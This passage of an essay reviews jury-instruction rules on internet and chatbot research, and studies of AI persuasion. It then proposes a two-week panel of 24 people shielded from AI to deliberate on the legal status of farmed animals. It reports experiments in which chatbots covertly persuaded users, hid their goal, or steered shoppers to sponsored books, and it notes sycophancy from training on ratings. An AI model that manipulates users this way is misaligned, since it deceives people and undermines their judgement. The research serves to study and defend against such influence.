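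Published court decisions reveal only a small part of the problem. Robinson's *Jury Instructions for the Modern Age* cites a Reuters search of reported American cases, apparently from around 2010. The search found 90 verdicts since 1999 that were challenged over jurors' online activities, more than half of them in the last two years of that period. Courts granted new trials or overturned the verdicts in 28 of the cases.

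Tom Munsterman estimated in 1995 that the United States held roughly 150,000 jury trials a year. If one juror in a thousand looked something up, and each jury had twelve people, about 1,800 juries a year would include such a juror. Over two years that would be 3,600 juries, and the roughly 50 challenged verdicts would amount to about one in 70 of them. Courts detect more breaches than this ratio implies, because the Reuters search would have missed many that trial judges dealt with themselves. But if the rate were the 5% that Thomas found in ordinary English cases, the share that led to a reported challenge would be nearly 40 times smaller.

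Courts have mostly operated without better data on whether jurors follow directions. An article in Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar, quotes an Australian judge's view that criminal jury trials would be pointless unless courts assumed that jurors do. The article adds that Australia has little data on the question.

### What courts tell jurors about technology

American federal judges can use model instructions from the Judicial Conference, the courts' policy-making body. Its *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2012) told jurors not to consult dictionaries, search the internet or use "any other electronic tools" to learn about the case or to help them decide it. They also named technology of the time, including Blackberries and MySpace.

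The Judicial Conference committee's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), a rewrite of its 2012 instructions, begins during voir dire, when the judge can ask whether anyone would be unable to comply. Each morning the judge asks the jurors whether they have learned or shared anything about the case outside court, even by accident. The judge can ask for a show of hands in open court or question each juror individually. Individual questioning seems more likely to get honest answers, since few people want to raise a hand in front of the judge, the lawyers and the other jurors.

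The 2020 version also warns jurors about information they did not seek. They might see relevant pop-ups or advertisements "through no fault of your own", and foreign governments might target them with misinformation. Jurors must ignore such material and tell the judge. The Federal Bar Association's *New Federal Jury Instructions Strengthen Social Media Cautions* (2020) reports that the judge who chaired the committee expected the new language to protect jurors more effectively, though this was not a test result.

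Regional federal courts publish their own model jury instructions, and some have not been updated to address chatbots. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, which serves courts in the western states, was last updated in August 2026. It bans all research and lists seven social media platforms, from Facebook to TikTok, on which jurors must not discuss the case. Neither it nor the end-of-trial version, the Ninth Circuit's *3.2 Consideration of Evidence*, mentions AI. The conduct instruction in the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), updated in March, still gives Blackberries as an example of a smartphone, but its commentary advises judges to insert current examples, so a judge in that circuit can name ChatGPT without waiting for a revision.

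Asking a chatbot about a party or a point of law is research, and all of these instructions forbid it. They are less clear about a juror who looks nothing up but describes the testimony to a chatbot and asks for help thinking it through. The Ninth Circuit forbids jurors to communicate about the case with "anyone", and a juror might reasonably think that this word doesn't cover a chatbot. The 2012 wording, which the Third Circuit still uses, covers this situation better because it bans electronic tools that "help you decide the case". The 2020 model dropped that phrase, though it tells deliberating jurors not to use any device to research or communicate about what they have heard in court.

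The National Law Review advises lawyers to ask for instructions that ban generative AI by name, and to question prospective jurors about their use of it. Naming AI is easy and should help jurors who don't think of using a chatbot as research. It would do little to stop a determined juror, as the 17 warnings in the Lehrmann trial suggest.

### Punishing jurors who do research

Penalties vary a good deal. California's model instruction for criminal trials, CALCRIM (2006), now includes an optional warning that jurors who break the rules may face jail, a fine or other punishment. Law & Crime reported that one juror had to pay more than $11,000 after his research caused a mistrial. The juror in the Lehrmann trial, by contrast, had committed no offence in the Australian Capital Territory, though some other places treat such research as a serious crime, according to Livings and Sarre (2022), in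 *Why was the Lehrmann trial aborted and what happens next?*

England made it an offence in 2015 for jurors to research their case, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The law, now section 20A of the Juries Act 1974, applies to jurors who intentionally seek information that they know, or should know, may be relevant to the case. Its definition of research includes "asking a question", so it covers chatbots even though Parliament wrote it years before ChatGPT existed. A separate offence covers passing the results to other jurors.

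The English offence applies only to sworn jurors, so it would not have covered the prospective juror in Georgia. It also does not cover jurors who come across information by accident, which is fair to them but does not prevent the exposure. There seems to be no good evidence on whether criminal penalties reduce juror research, partly because nobody has a reliable count of how often it happens.

### What AI adds

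Jurors can now come across AI-written material about their case without looking for it, because search engines often place an AI-written answer above the list of links. Suppose a juror in a lawsuit over a drug's side effects searches for advice for a parent who takes the same drug. The answer at the top of the page mentions that patients have sued the manufacturer and summarises the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires jurors to avoid outside information about the issues in the case as well as the case itself, so this juror has broken the rule.

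The 2020 federal instructions tell jurors not to click on relevant pop-ups to learn more. That works if the harmful information is on another page. A juror who sees an AI summary has already read the information by the time they realise what it is about, much as the jurors in the Palin case learned of the judge's decision from alerts on their phones. The only part of the instruction they can still follow is to tell the judge, and they will do so only if they recognise the problem.

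AI can also answer a juror's exact question. A National Law Review article gives the example of a juror in a personal injury case who asks a chatbot for the legal standard for negligence. The chatbot may give a confident answer, with citations, that is based on the wrong state's law or partly invented. The article argues that this is far more dangerous than a Wikipedia page, which most people recognise as informal and unverified.

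This comparison is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for it. Chatbots have also improved, and a juror who names the state may well get a correct answer. Even a correct answer is a problem, though, because neither side can challenge what the juror has read. The larger change is that a juror can describe the testimony to a chatbot and ask which witness to believe. Unlike a dictionary or a news report, the chatbot can answer, and it can keep responding to the juror's doubts until they go away. The other jurors would then hear the chatbot's reasoning as the juror's own opinion.

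The National Law Review also warns that courts will struggle to establish which chatbot a juror used, what the juror asked, what it answered and how the answer affected deliberations. The effect on deliberations is hard to establish for any outside information, but the rest may be easier than the article suggests, because many chatbots save whole conversations. In 2026, prosecutors used a defendant's ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a trial over the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles, according to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him* (2026). The jury could not agree on a verdict, and ten of the twelve jurors sided with the defence.

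A saved chatbot conversation shows the answer as well as the question, which makes it better evidence in one respect than a browser history. But investigators in the fire case already had a suspect whose records they wanted, while a court rarely has reason to suspect a particular juror. A juror can also delete a conversation or use a friend's account.

### Trying to examine a juror's phone

Even when lawyers suspect a juror, they may not get to see any records. Lindsay Clancy stood trial in Massachusetts in 2026 for murdering her three young children. Eleven jurors, most of whom believed she had postpartum psychosis, were ready to find her not criminally responsible, but one favoured conviction. The judge declared a mistrial on September 4.

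Two weeks later, Clancy's lawyer asked the court to investigate the juror who had disagreed. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, reports that the lawyer wanted the juror questioned about alleged phone use during deliberations, which Massachusetts prohibits, and about whether the juror had answered truthfully before and during the trial. The lawyer also wanted a record of the juror's calls and texts during court hours on each day of deliberation. Nobody has charged the juror, who denies lying on the questionnaire and says that jurors used their phones only during breaks.

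WRGA's *Lindsay Clancy holdout juror won’t have to turn over phone* (2026) reports that on October 21 Judge William Sullivan refused to hold a hearing. The defence wanted to challenge the mistrial, but Sullivan held that information that emerged afterwards could not show that declaring it had been wrong. He added that a court must not inquire into a juror's reasoning or the jury's discussions. His ruling did not establish whether the juror had used a phone improperly. It rested mainly on timing, so a court that wants to check jurors' conduct has a much better chance before the trial ends.

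The records of calls and texts might not have settled much anyway, because they do not show whether someone used a search engine or a chatbot. The defence also asked the court to preserve the sign-in sheets for jurors' phones and video from the corridor outside the jury room. These might show who had a phone at a given time, but probably not what was on the screen. To find out whether a juror had consulted a chatbot, the court would need to examine the phone or get records from the company that ran the chatbot.

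Such searches also warrant caution because they could discourage dissent. The defence asked to examine only the phone of the one juror who disagreed with the others, although the other jurors may have had similar opportunities to break the rules. If courts routinely allowed this after a mistrial, lone dissenters would know that holding out could expose their private messages, and some would give in. Checking every juror's phone in the same way, before anyone knew how they would vote, would avoid that pressure.

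Clancy's lawyers later asked for a note that the jury had sent the judge about a juror. According to Law360's *Clancy Atty Seeks Jury Note, Sidebar Discussions About Juror*, prosecutors objected that releasing it could make future juries reluctant to report problems. Their concern was reasonable, since the Australian judge learned about the background-check search only because the juror told the others and the foreperson reported it. Heavy penalties could also discourage reporting, because a juror who regrets asking a chatbot about the case is less likely to tell the judge if the confession could lead to prison.

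## Experiments on warning people about AI influence

A judge can forbid jurors to use chatbots during a trial but can't undo their years of earlier use. The organisers of an AI-free panel could at least tell members that AI may have influenced them and ask them to allow for it. Instructions to ignore publicity mostly fail with jurors, who can't tell which of their impressions came from it. By contrast, a warning about a chatbot's motives, given just before a conversation, roughly halves how far the chatbot shifts people's opinions. But a label saying that AI wrote something makes no measurable difference, and warnings have failed to protect people who write with a slanted AI assistant.

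### Slanted writing assistants

Many email programs and word processors now include AI writing assistants that suggest the next words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

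Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested warnings in a follow-up, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of the tests, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

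People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions shifted toward its position, which is surprising because people who disagree with an assistant are presumably the most likely to reject its suggestions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person changed. People who used the assistant, now running on GPT-4, moved towards its position, and the control group did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI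 help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some of these participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift, but the experiment split its participants among at least four groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The warning may also have been weakly worded. Dolan describes it as an explicit statement that the tool was biased, but Science News compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which most users have learned to ignore.

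Even a good warning to be suspicious of an AI's arguments might fail if people think those arguments are their own. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on those suggestions. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers thought the arguments were their own and felt in full control, since they could always edit the result.

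Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's points may come to mind more easily. The second explanation fits the people who accepted no suggestions somewhat better. If it is right, getting people to use an assistant less might not protect them. The 2026 paper *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports one way of doing that, but its title refers to reliance, and a writer can reject every suggestion and still absorb the assistant's view.

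### Labels on AI messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of notice. 1,601 Americans each read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

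Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Readers had noticed the labels, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label. The study was large enough to make it unlikely that the AI label reduced persuasion by more than about two points.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. That experiment measured people's opinions of the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether readers changed their minds. The second measure is what matters for a panel, because people can be persuaded by a source they look down on.

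### Warnings before a conversation

AI influences people more through conversation than through a written message. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants talked for an average of about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them. Their opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

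Information was the main thing that made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Models in the most persuasive set-ups also made more false claims, with about 30% of their factual statements inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

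Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reused 60 issues that had produced fairly strong effects in that study, along with its most effective prompt, and added disclosures. Their 1,500 British participants talked with a newer model instructed to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so. Participants who saw no notice shifted by 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated shifted by 13.1. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, and shifted by 6.3 points.

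The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew, including the group with no label. European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI since August 2026, and the experiment suggests the rule will do little to limit persuasion.

Like the 1997 jury experiments on suspicion, the notice that worked gave people reason to think that someone wanted to mislead them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also told all participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they had an obvious interested party to distrust, unlike someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about euthanasia.

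A more general warning can work too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no significant extra protection. The absolute benefit was only around two points on a 100-point scale, because many of the conversations changed opinions little even without a warning.

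These results are encouraging, but a warning can also keep people from learning something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of these views, but first some participants read that its training data was skewed towards sources friendly to the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

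This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Transcripts show that warned participants wrote more and argued back more, but they were arguing against the consensus of economists because they had heard that the AI favoured the other party. A panel given such a warning would be less influenced by AI but more often wrong on these questions.

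Training might teach people to be more discriminating. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants for a charitable donation, asked them for money for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but with only 274 people the true effect could be close to zero. The charity appeal also succeeded less often, so there is little sign yet that people learned which requests to resist.

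### Warning people after the fact

All the warnings that worked came before the AI had presented its argument. They are evidence about exposure during service, when organisers could remind panellists to be careful with any AI they might use that evening. A warning comes too late for exposure before service, so the relevant experiments there are those in which researchers revealed the influence afterwards.

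Warning people about AI influence has worked poorly in experiments. Telling writers about an AI assistant's bias after they had finished did not undo the shift in their opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, some of whom shopped for a book with a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles. Only 22.3% of those steered noticed any bias. When the researchers explained the manipulation, the share who preferred their book to a cash offer fell by only about five percentage points. Some may have kept the book because they had come to like it, which would be worrying if the same thing happened with a moral view.

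Waiting does somewhat better. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If that applied to their average shift of 9.4 points, three or four points would be left. In another experiment, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread.)

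AI persuasion evidently doesn't fade as completely as factual publicity did in the 1990 jury experiment, even though it relies heavily on facts. This may be because people forget the facts but keep the conclusion they drew from them. A month without chatbots is still the best-supported remedy for prior exposure, if members would really stop using them, but nobody has tested it on influence that built up over years.

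### Persuasion in everyday use

These experiments may exaggerate how much AI influence a panel's members would bring with them, because nearly all paid people to discuss a topic with an AI that was trying to persuade them. The social media result in the last section comes from a study closer to normal life, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After a month, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

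Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation at the end in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden version was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. But people who had more of these conversations were not more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect.

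This finding is reassuring about secret campaigns on one issue, but less so about people who bring their own questions to a chatbot, since those conversations more closely resemble the open argument that had the larger effect. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 5.75% of American conversations with its Claude models in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A chatbot's ordinary leanings can also affect its answers on every subject for years, while the experiment lasted two months and covered one policy. For a panel, past exposure probably matters most on questions that people often ask chatbots about, and hardly at all on obscure ones.

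### How far the jury results carry over

The AI experiments and the jury research have similar findings. People seldom notice what has influenced them. Telling them where a message came from, or that it has biased them, usually does little to reduce its influence, but giving them a reason to distrust it does more. Researchers in both fields also tend to choose material on which people are easily swayed. Gallegos and colleagues picked policies that few people had strong views on, and jury researchers pick close cases.

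The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because most AI experiments measure a position on a scale and a jury has to say yes or no. Velez and colleagues measured both, and found that their open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale and support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The slanted writing assistants also shifted people by nearly half a point, so they might change many votes too, though this depends on how many people start near the middle. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) looked at what people did as a result, and found sizeable effects there too.

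The effect of that open conversation is roughly .2 when expressed as a correlation. The fairest comparison is with the average of .32 for publicity before a trial, because people in the AI study answered right after the conversation, without hearing the other side. One conversation with a chatbot seems to have less effect than the publicity in a typical jury experiment. It is unknown whether opposing evidence would halve the chatbot's effect, as a trial seems to do with the effect of publicity.

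Even less is known about groups. The closest experiment is Song, Yang and colleagues' *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which 83 people prepared for a text chat with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them, or gave both sides. People who had talked to an opposing chatbot were more likely to change their opinion during the discussion, while those who had talked to a supportive one expressed more agreement with their human partner. This suggests that the effects of talking to an AI can carry over into a conversation between people. But the experimental groups were small, and each discussion involved only two people and took place immediately after the chatbot conversation.

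In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, participants who reflected with a neutral chatbot changed their opinions during that reflection, before they met their group, while participants in the other conditions changed theirs during the group discussion. If a panel's members had thought its question through with a chatbot the week before, an observer might see few opinions change in the sessions and conclude that the members had firm views of their own.

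No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI influence lasts through days of deliberation, and the jury research supports opposite guesses. Balanced briefings and questions to experts could weaken the influence, as trial evidence weakens the effect of pretrial publicity. But discussion could also strengthen it if most members arrive leaning the same way and the majority prevails.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot's influence lasts through deliberation by adding a step to a deliberative poll. A few weeks beforehand, they would randomly assign some participants to a persuasive chatbot conversation on the poll's topic and others to a chatbot conversation about travel. They would place the two sets of participants in separate discussion groups and compare their opinions after the final session. If half of the 0.36 effect remained, they would need about 970 people to have an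 80% chance of detecting it, and more in practice because members of a group influence one another. Testing whether a warning halved the remaining effect would require about four times as many people.

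## What the cases imply for a panel shielded from AI

Nobody seems to have run a panel shielded from AI yet, so anyone organising one would have to borrow methods from the courts. The table lists the courts' five remedies for publicity, along with the balanced exposure that researchers have tried on mock jurors, and compares each with what the organisers could do.

| Remedy | Exposure it addresses | What the evidence shows | Equivalent for an AI-free panel |
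|---|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | During service | It blocks most outside contact, but nobody has measured its effect on verdicts, and long isolation wears jurors down | A residential panel without phones or internet access |
| Screening | Prior | People are poor judges of their own impartiality, but detailed questions about attitudes help to predict their decisions | Questions about which AI tools people use, and for what |
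| Instruction | Both | Telling jurors to ignore publicity does not remove its effect, though a reason to distrust the source helps | A warning about AI influence, and a rule against using AI |
| Delay | Prior | Twelve days countered factual publicity but not emotional publicity, and over a third of a chatbot's effect lasted a month | Some weeks without chatbots before the panel meets |
| Change of venue | Prior | Far fewer people know of the case, though verdicts may not change | Recruiting where people use AI less |
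| Balanced exposure | Prior | Opposite slants can cancel out in verdicts, but jurors still misread the evidence | Choosing members whom AI has pushed in different directions |

Only sequestration physically keeps information out, and it starts when the panel members arrive. Screening and instructions are meant to address earlier exposure, but they depend on people knowing what has influenced them, which they often don't. Delay and change of venue don't depend on this self-knowledge, but they require a time or place that the influence hasn't reached, which is hard to find in the case of AI.

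### How AI influence differs from pretrial publicity

Newspaper coverage of a crime concerns one defendant and a few disputed facts, and a lawyer can call a witness to contradict it. Years of chatbot use could more generally affect the words people use for a problem, what they take for granted, and which questions they think matter. On a panel considering whether farmed animals should have the same legal protection as pets, a member who has often discussed food with a chatbot might assume that the issue is how much the animals suffer, and never ask whether people may own them at all. No witness could correct this, because the member hasn't got a fact wrong.

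Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describes how such influence might build up. An AI assistant gives good answers about daily life, where users can check them, so users come to trust it on questions where they can't. Eventually they let it summarise the news. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues worry that people who have explored a topic with a chatbot "may arrive with answers rather than questions". They add that asking a model to imagine the future may narrow the range of futures a group considers.

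These are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin. People who wrote with an AI assistant tended to take up its topics while believing that the ideas were their own. But eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinions on basic income. That experiment measured views on a single policy, though, and would probably have missed a change in what people took for granted.

A court can often find people who know little about a case by looking further away. Finding people who have not been exposed to AI is harder. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that 51% do not use chatbots, so organisers could fill a panel with people who don't use them. However, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. Even if every chatbot user reads these summaries, at least a fifth of those who don't use chatbots do too.

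Non-users also tend to be older and have lower incomes than other adults. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports from the same survey that 66% of people under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 64, and that use rises with income. At these rates, roughly six in ten non-users are 50 or older, compared with a little under half of all adults. Organisers could correct for age and income with quotas, but 76% of non-users say they avoid chatbots partly because they don't trust their accuracy, so a panel of non-users would be a poor choice for deciding how far to rely on AI.

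A narrower screen, excluding only people who have discussed the panel's question with a chatbot, would remove fewer people. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported, in the month before the midterms, that only 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about the elections. If the panel's question is no more popular a topic than that, organisers could use this screen and hardly change the make-up of the pool. They would still miss AI's broader influence on people's assumptions and vocabulary.

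A trial usually lasts days or weeks, but a serious moral inquiry might take years, which is too long to keep one panel sequestered. A long inquiry would therefore need a series of short panels, each with new members and a written record from the panels before it. Each panel would probably draw on a population more exposed to AI than the last, since the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. A judge can wait for press coverage to die down, but exposure to AI will keep growing while organisers wait, which is a good reason to hold the first panels soon and keep careful records of what their members thought.

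Finally, a panel needs someone to explain the subject. In a trial, two opposed parties supply the evidence and attack each other's witnesses. A moral panel has no such parties unless its organisers create them, and the experts they invite may have relied on AI. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, offers guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions, including to develop arguments for a policy. An expert who prepared this way could bring a chatbot's reasoning to the panel even if the room contained no devices.

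Citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group studies a public question and makes recommendations, have more experience with briefings than with AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, looked at close to 300 such processes. It recommends, in Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, that organisers publish the briefing documents and recordings of the speakers, and that members be able to question experts and advocates they have chosen themselves. A team independent of the authority that commissioned the assembly should run it, in some cases with oversight from a board of people who hold different views. These rules make it harder for organisers to slant the briefings in secret, but they would not reveal whether three experts with different politics had all consulted the same chatbot.

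### Proposals to protect deliberation from AI persuasion

AI safety researchers have proposed protections that go well beyond a single panel. One 2021 proposal is to decouple deliberation from competition. People and states compete for money, votes and military power, which pushes them towards ideas that spread well and towards whatever AI is available first. If AI systems could compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, people could take their time deciding what they wanted, and the outcome of the competition would not depend on how fast they thought.

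Sequestering a panel does something similar on a tiny scale, since nobody can advertise to its members or lobby them for two weeks. Both have the problem of prior exposure, because people who spend years competing before they deliberate will have changed by the time they start. Persuasion also complicates the larger proposal, because people learn from one another through the same conversations in which they manipulate one another. Groups could think separately for a while, but they might then distrust each other too much to compare conclusions. A panel would have a smaller version of this problem when it tried to convince outsiders that nobody had steered it.

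Barnes was particularly concerned about persuasion. She thought the greater danger might come after engineers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still weren't philosophically competent enough to stop persuasive AI from damaging their reflection. This is partly because developers can easily collect ratings of whether users liked an answer, and systems trained on those ratings tend to tell people what they want to hear. Moral questions are especially vulnerable to this because users can report that an argument was convincing, but there is no agreed way to check that it was right.

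*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests four kinds of protection:

- Developers avoid building very persuasive systems, or society limits how much time people spend with AI.
- Society learns to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and bans the manipulative ones or attaches disclaimers to them.
- Individuals use AI filters that identify manipulative content.
- People get other defences, such as training in critical thinking and ways to verify that they are talking to a human.

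Barnes was most hopeful about disclaimers or bans and about filters. Later experiments support disclaimers only when the disclaimers give people a reason for distrust. Filters might protect the public quite well, but a panel meant for comparison couldn't use one, because an AI system would be choosing what the panel's members read. Such a panel can more easily adopt two other measures, limiting time spent with AI by taking away phones and verifying human authorship by checking where its documents came from.

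Barnes also warned that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AI may try to protect themselves and their children by allowing only material that fits their ideology, until the groups can hardly cooperate. This is a strong argument against isolation as a way of life, but a much weaker one against sequestering a panel in a hotel for two weeks, provided that the panel hears opposing views and publishes its reasons.

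### Whether to exclude AI or disclose it

Courts try to exclude information about the case that neither side has had a chance to test. They accept that jurors bring their upbringing, jobs and politics with them and use these to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. They also allow testimony from an expert paid by one side, because the other side can cross-examine that expert. By the same principle, a panel could hear AI-made material if its members knew where it came from and someone was there to challenge it.

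For a panel whose job is to decide well, organisers could present an AI system's answer much as a lawyer presents an exhibit, along with the model's name, the full prompt and the complete output. An opponent might then show that a small change in the prompt reverses the answer, or ask a specialist to check the factual claims.

*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a more limited use of AI in a German town, where an assembly discussed how to encourage democratic participation. Members could ask a chatbot questions at any time, and it drew on a database of what the experts had told the assembly. This confines the AI to material that members have already had a chance to question, although it still selects which parts to mention.

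Chwalisz and colleagues offer a useful way to decide which uses of AI a deciding panel should allow, based on how much of the members' deliberative work the AI takes over. Transcription and translation take over almost none. A draft summary does some of the work, but members can correct it. An AI that interprets the whole discussion for members takes over the activity the assembly exists for. Chwalisz and colleagues describe organisers who give a transcript to a language model and then present its summary to members as "what you said".

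A panel meant as an independent comparison needs a stricter rule, because even an excellent AI argument would compromise its independence. Suppose a moral question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and an AI adviser and a panel each find it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement between them raises the chance that the AI is right from 70% to about 84%. If the panel adopts the AI's answer half of the time, agreement raises it only to about 75%. If the panel always adopts the AI's answer, the chance stays at 70%.

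In this example, a disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right to 50%, whether the panel never copies the AI or copies it half the time. Copying only makes disagreement rarer, reducing it from 42% of questions to 21%. A panel whose members have used chatbots for years may therefore still be worth running, but observers should pay more attention when it disagrees with AI than when it agrees. The reasoning fails if members reject AI's views out of suspicion, since their disagreement would then provide little evidence about the question.

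One panel could serve both purposes if its members first reached a conclusion without AI and wrote down their reasons. The organisers would lock that record before members heard the best AI-made arguments, challenged them, and decided whether to change anything. The locked record would provide the comparison, and the later conclusion is probably the better guide to action. The stage without AI has to come first because members cannot return to an independent view after they have heard the AI's arguments.

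### A two-week panel of 24 people

Suppose organisers want an independent answer to the question about farmed animals. They bring 24 people to a hotel for two weeks and divide them into two groups of 12 that never meet. This gives them two conclusions, and a breach in one group won't necessarily compromise the other. A few reserves also attend, because the Simpson trial showed how quickly a long case can use up alternates.

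#### Choosing the members

The organisers invite candidates at random and interview them one at a time, which avoids the problem in the Gipson case, where the whole venire heard one man's answer. The interviewers ask which AI tools candidates used in the past month, how often, whether they have ever asked one about animals, diet or farming, and whether friends or colleagues pass on answers from chatbots. Candidates can check their saved conversations before they reply. The interviewers don't ask whether candidates can be fair, because research on voir dire supports asking specific questions instead of relying on people's view of their own impartiality.

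The organisers then exclude anyone who has discussed the topic with a chatbot and select a panel from the rest that matches the population, including in how much its members use AI. Citizens' assemblies already match members by demographics and sometimes by attitudes, according to Chwalisz. But the screening still misses influence that candidates never noticed, and nobody has tested the screening questions.

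The organisers could also ask members to avoid chatbots for a month beforehand, which is the best-supported way to weaken chatbots' earlier influence on them. Many would struggle to comply, since Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, and the organisers can't supervise members in their offices. Even a member who complied fully would probably still be influenced to some degree.

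#### Life in the hotel

Members hand over their phones and laptops when they arrive. The Palin jurors received news alerts while obeying their instructions, so telling members to be careful wouldn't be enough. The other rules follow the looser ones of the Kraft jury, which seems to have coped well with a stay of about the same length. Members can close their doors and make private calls on the hotel's landlines.

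The panel's members go home on the fourteenth day, whether or not they agree. The Simpson jury, which could leave as soon as it had a verdict, took less than four hours to reach one. A fixed date removes the incentive to agree quickly in order to leave, though a tired member might still give up an argument to have a quiet evening.

Members could also encounter AI-shaped information through private calls, since a husband might repeat what a chatbot told him about pigs. For a 90% chance that none of the 24 members encounters such information about the topic, each member's risk over the two weeks would have to stay below about one in 230. Asking families to avoid the subject would help, but probably not enough to bring the risk that low. Listening to the calls would reduce it further, but would subject members to the constant monitoring that the Simpson jurors endured.

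#### Sources and experts

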